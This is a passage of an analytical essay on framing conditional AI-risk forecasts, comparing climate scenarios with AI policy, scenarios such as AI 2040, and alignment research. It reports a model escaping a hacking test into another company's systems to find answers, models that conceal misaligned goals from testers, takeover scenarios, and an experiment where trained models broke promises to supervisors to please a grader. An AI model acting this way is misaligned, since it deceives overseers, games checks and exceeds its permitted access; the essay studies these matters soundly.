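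van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, applied the idea to energy. They took the four storylines from 2000 and a model of the world's energy system with 26 uncertain inputs, including population, economic growth, oil resources and the cost of renewable energy. For each storyline they kept a central value for every input and added a range around it. Many published ranges were not tied to any storyline. In those cases they usually gave each storyline half of the published range, choosing the upper part if the storyline called for a high value and the lower part if it called for a low one. They then ran the model 750 times per storyline with different combinations of inputs.

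Total emissions over the century came to 800–1,200 billion tonnes of carbon in B1 and 1,200–2,500 billion tonnes in the other three storylines. B1's emissions were lower mainly because its people prefer clean fuels and its technology improves quickly. Emissions in A1, A2 and B2 overlapped a great deal despite the storylines' very different politics and economics. The most important unknowns also differed between storylines. For example, population mattered more in A2 than elsewhere, and improvements in energy efficiency mattered more in A1.

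The ranges are less firm than a reader might infer from the 750 runs, because their width depends partly on the rule of halving published ranges. They also apply only if there is no climate policy. Governments have since adopted climate policies, so we can't check the ranges against actual outcomes. If AI companies slowed down, we would also be unable to check forecasts that assumed they never would.

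### Attempts to weight the scenarios

Ho and colleagues asked experts directly about emissions in 2100. At three meetings in 2016 and 2017, they recruited people who build or use climate scenarios, and they analysed answers from 66 of them. They divided the possible emissions into six ranges. For each of the 15 possible pairs of ranges, the experts moved a slider to show how much more likely one range was than the other. The researchers calculated the probabilities that best fitted each person's answers. People find comparisons easier to judge than absolute probabilities, and this method guarantees that the results add up to 100%.

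The first group, of 38 experts, assumed that climate policies would be mild at best. Its median estimate for emissions in 2100 was 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 40 billion today. A second group of ten gave 71 billion under the same assumption and 57 billion under the Paris Agreement. In the third group, 16 of 18 experts expected lower emissions under the agreement than without it. The experts did not consider all emission levels equally likely. Only three of the 66 had a median in the range of the pathway with the heaviest fossil fuel use, and none had a higher one.

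The experts disagreed widely, though. The middle half of the first group's answers spanned 37 billion tonnes, more than twice the difference that the Paris Agreement made in the second group. The question about the agreement was also ambiguous. Under its wording, a "realistic trajectory" given the current state of climate policy, one expert could assume that countries would keep their promises while another forecast that they would break them. Some experts refused to take part because they objected to putting probabilities on scenarios, so we can't infer from the 66 who did how many people in the field accept the idea.

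*How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025) went further and put probabilities on climate policy itself. The paper came from the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, and was written with investors in mind. To value a coastal hotel, an investor has to average over what might happen to it, which requires probabilities.

Rebonato and colleagues began with 5,905 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon. Economists recommend taxing emissions at this rate, but politicians have chosen much weaker policies. Rebonato's team therefore shifted the average down from about $157 per tonne to between $30 and $70, to match what emitters pay. Their second method ignores these estimates and assumes as little as possible beyond today's carbon price and a limit on what the world could afford.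 With each method, they converted carbon prices into speeds of cutting emissions, estimated the warming for each speed, and averaged the results, weighting each by the probability of that speed. The same arithmetic turns conditional estimates of AI risk into an overall estimate.

One paper found a 35–40% chance that warming in 2100 will exceed 3 °C and at most a few percent chance of keeping it to 1.5 °C. These figures are approximate. The paper's summary gives a median of about 2.75 °C, but its detailed results give 2.9–3.0 °C, which would put the chance of exceeding 3 °C closer to one half.

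Rebonato and colleagues are reassured that their two methods gave similar answers. I am less reassured, because both methods set the average carbon price to match today's, and so assume that future politicians will on average be about as reluctant to price carbon as present ones. That may be a reasonable assumption for an investor, but a government deciding whether to triple its carbon price would be using a forecast that already assumes it probably won't.

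### The newest scenarios

Detlef van Vuuren, who worked on both the 2008 study and the 2019 survey, also led the design of the scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment, which again have no probabilities. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain that probabilistic forecasts of emissions require subjective judgments that researchers in the field don't widely share. They require only that every scenario be "plausible", and leave its likelihood to later research.

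The scenarios still involve some judgments of likelihood. "Plausible" means having a non-negligible likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped the old set's highest emissions as implausible because renewable energy has become cheap and countries have adopted climate policies. They also expect scenarios at the extremes to be less likely than those in the middle.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran all seven scenarios through 841 versions of a simple climate model.

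| Scenario | What the world does | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, median and 5–95% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Rolls back climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Keeps the policies of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | Acts strongly only after mid-century | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-low | Starts stronger cuts in 2040 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
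| Low | Aims to stay below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Cuts later, then removes CO2 on a large scale | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Cuts as fast as is plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The old top scenario led to about 1.7 °C more warming than current policies do now. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for only about 0.7 °C of this gap. The rest exists because the old scenario was never particularly likely. Anyone who mistook it for a forecast would therefore conclude that the world had made more than twice as much progress as it has. Schneider had warned that users would supply their own probabilities, which can lead to this kind of error.

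### Does AI have an equivalent of emissions?

The table also shows why conditional estimates work well for climate. Between the lowest and highest scenarios, every extra 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds roughly half a degree. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) also shows a nearly straight-line relationship between total emissions and warming. Total emissions are a single measurable quantity that sums up the effect of many decisions about power stations, cars and forests. Whether emissions fell because of a treaty or a recession makes little difference to the temperature. Scientists can also study how the climate responds to emissions without forecasting elections.

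The most obvious candidate for AI is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Companies can measure it and governments could limit it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tracked training compute in a set of AI scenarios that show the appeal and weakness of using it.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a think tank paper, presents five scenarios, each with alternative endings, and arranges them by how fast AI advances and how few organizations control it. The think tank started with nine yes-or-no questions about the future. Some concern decisions, such as whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, sign a binding agreement that restricts advanced AI. Others are closer to facts about the technology, such as whether anyone knows how to keep AI systems aligned once humans can no longer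 judge their work. The nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results with help from outside experts.

The team decided against giving likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to think about every scenario and the decisions that could lead to it. The lack of likelihoods doesn't justify treating the scenarios as equally likely, which Wigley and Raper did with emissions scenarios. For example, the team left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It omitted them because misuse matters more to policy, not because it thought they were unlikely.

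Training compute initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest scenario, The Plateau, by 3.5 in the fastest, Take-off, and by 3.25 in both Diplomacy and Arms Race. A climate scientist would expect about the same warming in two worlds with the same emissions, but Diplomacy and Arms Race differ greatly in how governments behave and in the dangers they face.

The same training run can lead to different futures. In The Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI begins a run in 2027 with five times more compute than any earlier public model. In one ending, the model is only slightly better, investors leave, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and outsiders remove its safeguards, which sets off a wave of cyberattacks. The run is the same size in both endings, but they differ in how well the method works, which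 nobody chose, and in the rival's decision to publish.

The think tank itself warns that compute and capability don't rise together in any simple way, partly because better training methods get more out of the same compute. A limit on compute would therefore allow more capable models each year, unless governments kept lowering the limit.

The AI scenarios also make it hard to isolate the effect of a choice, because they change decisions and technical facts together. Comparing a scenario that has an international agreement with one that doesn't won't show what the agreement would achieve, because AI may also advance faster in one of them. A fairer comparison would change only the agreement and keep the technical assumptions the same. Hausfather used the same 841 versions of the climate model for every emissions scenario, so the differences in his table come from emissions alone.

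Years of delay, like compute, would be an imperfect measure. Greenblatt put the risk far higher with almost no time for safety work than with about ten years, but a delay helps only if people use it well. A company could spend two years finding out why its models deceive their users, or stockpiling chips to use when the pause ends. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but the effect of a delay also depends on who delays. If nine AI companies wait five years and a tenth doesn't wait, the average delay of four and a half years is a poor guide to the risk from the tenth.

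Climate science's other advantage is that researchers can study the physical response separately, but this separation is partly a simplification. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume that warming does not affect the economy or emissions in their scenarios, and leave the study of damage to other researchers. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most in the scenarios with the most warming. In AI, the same simplification would leave out much of what decides the outcome, because people may react quickly to what AI systems do. In Diplomacy, for example, a major accident in 2028 sharply slows the growth of compute.

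AI systems could also change how fast compute grows. In an ending called Loss of Control, compute grows faster in 2031 and 2032 because AI systems are trying to consolidate their power. Someone who estimated the risk "given rapid growth in compute" would then include worlds where the catastrophe caused the growth.

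## Which factors should be conditions and which uncertainties?

Climate scientists can hold one measurable quantity, emissions, fixed while they estimate warming. AI has no equally convenient quantity, so anyone preparing a risk estimate has to decide for each factor whether to fix it at a stated value or leave it uncertain. It helps to ask whether the person using the estimate can set the factor, whether its probability is the same whichever option that person chooses, whether research could settle it, and whether anyone could check that it holds. Each of these four tests gives poor answers in some cases.

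### The tests and where they fail

A government that can require safety testing needs one estimate with the requirement and another without it, so the requirement should be a condition. But decision-makers usually have only partial control over what happens. A legislature can pass a law but can't make every company obey it. The condition should therefore describe the action the decision-maker controls, such as "if Congress passes this law", rather than "if companies test their models properly".

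The control test also misses some useful conditions. A foundation can't control how hard alignment is, but it may still want to know the risk if alignment is easy and the risk if it is hard. If it would fund different projects in the two cases, it should consider paying for research into how hard alignment is.

Act-independence requires that a state's probability not depend on the option chosen. This requirement is easier to overlook, and ignoring it can make a bad argument look like a proof. Suppose a company is deciding whether to test a new model. It values a good outcome at 100 and a catastrophe at 0, and testing subtracts 5 from either value.

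| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | −5 | 95 |
| Don't test it | 0 | 100 |

Not testing is better by 5 in both columns, which decision theorists call dominance. Dominance lets us choose without asking how likely the states are only if the states are act-independent, meaning that our choice doesn't change their probabilities. Here, testing does change them. If it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, testing is worth 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 95 = 85, and not testing is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70.

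The company can fix the table by choosing columns that describe the model as it already is. Say there is a 70% chance that the model is harmless, a 20% chance that it has a dangerous flaw that tests would find and engineers would fix, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that tests would miss. Testing doesn't change these probabilities. If the model has a detectable flaw, testing is worth 95 and not testing is worth 0, so neither option is better in every column. The expected values are still 85 for testing and 70 for not testing.

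This repair is harder when the factor is another actor's future behavior, because what a rival government does in 2028, for example, isn't a settled fact today. In practice, analysts can give such a factor a separate probability for each option. A factor that fails the act-independence test can therefore remain an uncertainty rather than become a condition. Almost all social factors fail the test to some degree, but analysts can ignore the failure when the choice has little effect on the factor.

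Asking whether research could settle a factor is a rough way to tell whether it already has a true value. Research could establish how well a training method prevents deception, but not whether Congress will pass a law in 2028, because nobody has decided yet. The test is only rough because pollsters can learn a lot about how senators intend to vote, even though the vote is still a choice.

Some technical questions also have definite answers that may stay hidden from the people who need them until it is too late to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, discusses this problem in the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A misaligned system that understands its situation might conceal its goals until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on testing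 to reveal the worst failures.

To check whether a factor is defined clearly enough, decision analysts imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future event but refuses to interpret anything. She could say whether every company that trains a model above a stated size will let an outside body test it before release, but not whether "companies take safety seriously", because that requires interpretation.

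A condition can pass this test and still leave out what matters. Kokotajlo runs exercises in which people play presidents, companies and AI systems. In one of them, the players limited the computing power used to develop AI but had no way to see what companies were doing with it. The limits lasted several years, during which alignment research made little progress. Then a new American administration lifted them, and misaligned AI took over. He recalls something like this happening about twice. "Governments limit compute for several years" was true in those games, and anyone could have checked it, but knowing it would have helped little in estimating the danger.

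### Influence diagrams and Lempert's lists

An influence diagram is a type of drawing that analysts have used since the 1970s to represent a decision. Rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for uncertain events, and a diamond for whatever the decision-maker wants to achieve or avoid. An arrow into an oval means that the event's probabilities depend on whatever is at the other end. An arrow into a rectangle means that the decision-maker will know what is at the other end before deciding.

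For example, a government may be deciding whether to pass a law requiring companies to test their models. In the diagram, the law is a rectangle, and careful testing, alignment difficulty and catastrophe are ovals. Arrows run from the law to careful testing, and from both careful testing and alignment difficulty to catastrophe. No arrow runs from the law to alignment difficulty, which shows that alignment difficulty is act-independent. If the government will see the results of a research program before it votes, an arrow also runs from those results to the law.

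Suppose the law would raise the chance of careful testing from 30% to 80%. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe, averaged over alignment difficulty, is 5% with careful testing and 20% without it. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% with the law and 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5% without it.

An analyst who made careful testing a condition would get 5% in both cases and conclude that the law was useless. The law reduces the risk by making careful testing more likely, so holding testing fixed removes the effect the government wants to measure. A factor on the path between a decision and its result should stay uncertain, even if it is easy to define and somebody else can control it.

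Influence diagrams have two weaknesses for AI risk. Their arrows can't form a loop, which is awkward because accidents lead to laws that prevent further accidents. Analysts get around this by drawing separate ovals for each year, but the diagram soon becomes unreadable. A standard diagram also has only one decision-maker, so a rival government's choices appear in an oval, as an uncertainty.

Robert Lempert's method for climate policy tests each option in thousands of possible futures. He and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation sort factors into four lists. *Levers* are the actions decision-makers could take. *Outside uncertainties* are things they can't control that affect how well those actions work. *Relationships* describe how levers and uncertainties together produce results, and *measures* are the standards people use to judge those results. The testing law is a lever, and alignment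 difficulty is an outside uncertainty. The effect of fines on companies' conduct is a relationship. The measures might include deaths, economic growth and the risk of dictatorship.

This method needs no probabilities at the start, and people have to say which catastrophe they mean when they list the measures. Other people's reactions can go in the list of relationships, since they are neither levers nor fully outside the decision-maker's influence. But a disputed forecast can look like a mechanism once it is on that list. For example, "If America slows down, China overtakes it" is mostly a guess about what the Chinese government and Chinese companies would do, though it sounds like a fact about how the world works.

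### Congress and the start-up

Both tools require someone to name the decision-maker first, and which factors count as conditions and which as uncertainties depends on who that is. One example is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

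Congress can choose whether to pass the bill. A start-up with ten employees has no control over that choice, so it can put a probability on the bill passing and plan for both results. A single representative controls one of the 435 votes in the House, so her vote is a choice, but the law is still uncertain. A large AI company can lobby, so it should treat the law as an uncertainty whose probability depends a little on what the company does.

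One published number can't serve all of these readers, but a forecaster who doesn't know who will read the estimate can publish the risk if the bill passes, the risk if it doesn't, and the probability that it passes. The start-up can then average the two risks, weighted by that probability, while Congress can compare them and ignore the probability.

The table below applies the tests from the point of view of Congress.

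| Factor | Can Congress set it? | Same probability whatever Congress does? | Could research settle it? | A version someone could check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Yes, within the US | Does not apply, since this is the choice | No, Congress decides it | A named bill is in force by a given date | Condition |
| Lab conduct | Partly | No, companies respond to laws | Present conduct only | Outsiders test every frontier model before release | Uncertain, with a probability for each bill |
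| Compute supply | Partly, through export controls and limits on data centers | No | Mostly, for chips that already exist | No training run exceeds a stated size | Condition if Congress sets a limit, otherwise uncertain |
| Alignment difficulty | No | Nearly | Perhaps, but maybe too late | Hard to write | Uncertain, with one probability |
| Speed of progress | Partly | No | Only in part | AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2028 | Uncertain, with a probability for each bill |
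| Warning incidents | No | No, testing prevents some and reveals others | No | An AI system causes at least 50 deaths | Uncertain, with a probability for each bill |
| Rival states | No | No, they react | Present capabilities only | China admits foreign inspectors to its data centers | Uncertain, with a probability for each bill |
| AI systems' own behavior | Not directly | No, it depends on training and safeguards | Only if the systems don't hide it | A model copies itself to outside computers | Uncertain, with a probability for each bill |

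Most of the factors are uncertainties that need a separate probability for each bill, so an estimate for five bills needs five forecasts of lab conduct and five of how rival states react. Forecasters can save some work by splitting a factor that the bills only partly affect. The speed of progress, for example, depends on how fast the best available methods could improve AI and on how fast companies choose to go. Congress has little short-term influence on the methods, so one probability for them may be enough for all the bills, while the companies' pace needs a probability for each bill.

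Warning incidents are hard to classify because they also affect what Congress does. In July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. In a statement published by Representative Trahan's office, Representative Houchin cited a breakout from the same week in arguing for the FRONTIER Act. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days of the Hugging Face incident. A forecast of new laws therefore depends on a forecast of incidents. A law that requires testing and reporting will in turn change how many incidents happen and how many of them the public hears about.

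Legislators can't choose how AI systems behave, so that behavior resembles a state of nature. But a capable system might behave well when it expects a test and badly when it doesn't, which is more like an opponent than a fixed but unknown fact. Kokotajlo's exercises deal with this by having a human player act for the AI systems and decide whether they are aligned, so alignment is a choice for that player and a state of nature for the others.

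### Why "regulation" is too vague

The table treats regulation as a condition only when someone names a bill, because bills can differ widely, as recent proposals in Congress do. The FRONTIER Act relies on audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Senator Mark Warner's package of bills, which The Framework also describes, covers safety testing before release, data centers, consumer AI agents and a fund for workers. The draft Great American AI Act includes a voluntary federal testing program, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

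Other proposals add to the confusion. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

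A forecaster who has to estimate the risk "if the United States regulates AI" could have any of these in mind. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 18% under a law that requires audits and 12% under a law that requires government testing before release. One thinks that if either law passes, there is a 75% chance it will be the audit law, and answers 16.5%. The other puts that chance at 25% and answers 13.5%. Their answers differ only because they made different political forecasts, which the condition was supposed to exclude.

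Even naming a bill may not be enough to define a condition, because a federal law's effect depends partly on the state laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. To estimate the effect of such a bill, a forecaster may have to predict what the states would have done without it and subtract the protection their laws would have given.

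The date a law passes matters too. If Congress passed a law in the middle of 2027 and its main measures took 18 months to start, they would begin around the end of 2028. That is also Kokotajlo's median date for AI systems taking over all AI research. If he is right, there is an even chance that the law would have little effect before the period he considers most dangerous.

When a forecast is conditional on a bill becoming law, it is better to define the condition by the few features that affect the risk most. One is whether the government can stop a model before training, before release or only after it has caused harm. Another is whether the regulator has ever used that power. A condition that specified the bill's exact text, its starting date and the regulator's budget would probably never come true, because Congress amends bills constantly.

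### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a long scenario that separates its conditions from its forecasts more openly than most. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Their agreement, Plan A, prohibits the very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research. Companies publish what happens in their training data centers, and developers in several countries reach similar levels of capability. If the deal breaks down, governments can destroy the chips built since it began. *AI 2040* tests the proposal by describing, year by year, how it might work in practice, a method the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare.

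Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "everything's a prediction except for the key recommendations". Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, speaks only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the text makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries "behave naturally", which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to.

China's agreement is therefore a forecast. The authors think it plausible because China has similar worries about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Their forecast also depends on what America does. In shorter scenarios where America races ahead, uses its lead for a few months of caution, or sabotages Chinese AI, negotiations fail because America won't let China verify American compliance. A factor that isn't act-independent, such as China's consent, should be treated this way,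 as an uncertainty with a different forecast for each American option.

The American side is less clear-cut because America isn't a single decision-maker. A president in 2029 could propose the deal but couldn't choose what the presidents of 2033 and 2037 do with it. The authors also recommended only what they could imagine politicians accepting, since they didn't want a plan that amounted to "Listen to us and do everything we say forever". They had therefore already used a forecast about American politics to narrow the list of choices before they fixed any of them.

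The citizens' dividend, a payment to people whose jobs AI has taken, mixes a choice with a forecast. Alexander says it begins at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The government pays it first to Americans and later to everyone in the world, but foreigners get less. Kokotajlo calls this a grey area. His group recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but the lower payment to foreigners is more of a prediction, and in the long run he would want equal payments. For an American president, the ratio between the two payments would be as much a choice as the dividend itself, but the president couldn't learn from the scenario whether equal payments would make the deal more stable.

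The probabilities also depend on what the condition means. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current racing conditions. In the scenario, America chooses well throughout, but the 15% presumably allows for mistakes. Kokotajlo's biggest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous system they think is safe, most likely in the early years, and his next biggest is that the deal will break down. His 15% is best read as the risk if governments adopt the plan, which is higher than the risk if they also carry it out perfectly.

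The 5–20% chance of adoption matters to people who can't adopt the plan themselves. In another interview, Kokotajlo gave an overall figure of 70%. A column by the company Timewell points out that this figure was for a huge catastrophe in which AI systems take control, not for extinction alone. If the 70% and the 15% cover roughly the same event, the risk without Plan A must be between 73% and 84%. An advocate who raised the plan's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points would then lower the overall risk by about 6 or 7 points, if the plan itself causes the difference. A president who could adopt the plan would care much more about the gap between 15% and the risk of the alternatives.

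Kokotajlo's exercises provide a little evidence about that gap. In about ten of the roughly 100 his group has run, the organizers stated at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to try something like Plan A, and the players had to work out the details and decide whether to go through with it. These games went much better on average, although a few still ended very badly. Ten games are a small sample, and people who design a plan may be good at imagining how it could succeed. But the starting assumption is a sensible condition, because it fixes the decision to try and leaves the result open.

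### Fixing the ban in the survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, estimates the risk from the opposite direction, starting with four ways humanity might survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, either because the science is too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). If it does become that powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so the paper multiplies the probabilities of each one failing, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

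Three of these protections depend at least partly on facts about the technology, but the ban is mainly a political choice. The philosophers give the ban a probability along with the rest, so their result is an overall estimate. In a footnote, they suggest that the chance of doom "conditional on a safety strategy" might be more relevant for choosing a strategy. They don't calculate this chance, but their examples contain enough numbers to do so.

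The table below uses four of their five imaginary forecasters and omits an extreme optimist whose view they reject. The overall risk is the product of the four protections' chances of failure, so removing the ban leaves the product of the other three. The "cultural plateau fan" gives the protections success rates of 5%, 30% (the ban), 20% and 10%, so the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 47.9%. Without a ban, it is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 68.4%.

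| Forecaster | Chance of a ban | Overall risk | Risk with no ban | Risk if a ban passes and has a 60% chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Alignment fan | 20% | 21.6% | 27% | 10.8% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% | 27.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% | 29.2% |

The cultural plateau fan's and the pessimist's overall estimates differ by almost 18 percentage points, but their estimates assuming no ban differ by only 4.5. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether humanity will ban the research, and an argument about how dangerous AI is would leave most of it unresolved.

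Cappelen and colleagues define a cultural plateau as a ban that works, and they have thousands of years in mind, so assuming a ban in their sense gives a risk of zero for everyone. A legislature can only pass a ban that may or may not last, which is why the last column includes an invented 60% chance of success. That column also assumes that a failed ban leaves the other protections unchanged. But researchers might use the time to make AI safer, or companies might stockpile chips and then race faster once the ban ended.

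The paper also gives a good example of how act-independence can fail. A safety technology can make a ban on dangerous research less likely by preventing an accident that might have persuaded governments to impose one. An accident is more likely to persuade them if it is large, clearly the fault of an AI system and hard to prevent with a small technical fix. Suppose the technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody then feels a need to restrict AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

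The alignment fan gives monitoring a 40% chance of working if everything else fails. Better monitoring that raised this to 60% would seem to cut the overall risk from 21.6% to 14.4%. But if the resulting drop in accidents also reduced the chance of a ban from 20% to 10%, the risk would fall only to 16.2%, a quarter less than the apparent benefit. It is unclear how strongly accidents affect bans. Cappelen and colleagues point out that nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build, but that cars kill more than a million people a year and polluted air about seven million, and governments have banned neither cars nor most of the machines that pollute.

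## Is alignment difficulty outside anyone's control?

In the table of factors for Congress, alignment difficulty was the only one that had the same probability under every bill. Congress can fund alignment research, but neither Congress nor a company's board can decide by vote whether a training method will work on a system more capable than the people training it. Seen this way, alignment difficulty resembles the cook's sixth egg, which is good or rotten before anyone touches it.

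The comparison is imperfect because developers choose what kind of system to build, how to train it and how long to work on safety before deploying it, and all of these choices affect how likely they are to succeed.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of the view that alignment difficulty is an unknown fact. The company thought that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible, and divided this range into three scenarios.

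| Scenario | What is true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training on human feedback, are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps turn to the effects of AI on society |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
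| Pessimistic | People cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are | Collect the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world stops building dangerous AI |

Anthropic said that one of its top priorities was finding out which scenario we are in, because the right response differs so much between them. It also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Good behavior from today's models is therefore weak evidence about which scenario is true.

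Anthropic's researchers have since become more positive about current models without ruling out the harder scenarios. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. He used a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be trivial, or as hard as inventing the steam engine, landing on the Moon or solving P versus NP, a computer science problem that had been open for more than fifty years. Hubinger placed alignment at the easy end, and expected developers to succeed, if they only have to train away bad behavior they can detect. But he argued that it could still be as hard as the Moon landing, and that there was little evidence to rule this out.

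When a commenter on the post suggested that current levels of investment were working, Hubinger agreed that they were for now, but he expects trouble when people have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his colleague Jan Leike as saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. On this account, the difficulty of alignment depends on how capable the system is, and developers choose when to build a more capable one.

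Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (August 2026) also treats misalignment as something that depends on how developers train a model. It argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout the company's models' behavior is very unlikely. One of its four supporting claims is that the "specific training processes" Anthropic used are somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment. This claim would not support that conclusion if every training process carried the same danger.

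### How one training run changed a model

Much of the recent evidence that training matters concerns reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

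To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They started with copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two duplicates of each copy on thousands of invented documents, including memos and news articles. One duplicate learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership prefers, never how AI models respond, so the duplicates had no behavior to imitate.

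The researchers then gave each duplicate a coding job that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late model broke its promise about 87% of the time, as in the table. It became mostly honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded.

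The gap might widen because a later model absorbs documents better, without any change in what it is trying to do. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. On 14 coding tests, they instilled beliefs about trivial matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader rather than users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little over training.

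These results come from one company's training run, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One possible reason is that the method doesn't work as well on other models. If it does work on Olmo, the two results suggest that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking under some training recipes and not others, which would give developers more control over the outcome.

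### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

OpenAI did not set out to train a model that cares about its grader. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how such a trait can spread anyway, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

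The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more reward than answers without it. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its answers. Those answers earn a reward 60% of the time, and the rest earn one 40% of the time. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share with the trait rises to 27% after one round, 65% after five and more than 90% after ten. The trait can spread without causing the higher scores, as long as it tends to occur in the same answers as something that does. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely matched how traits changed in language models they trained.

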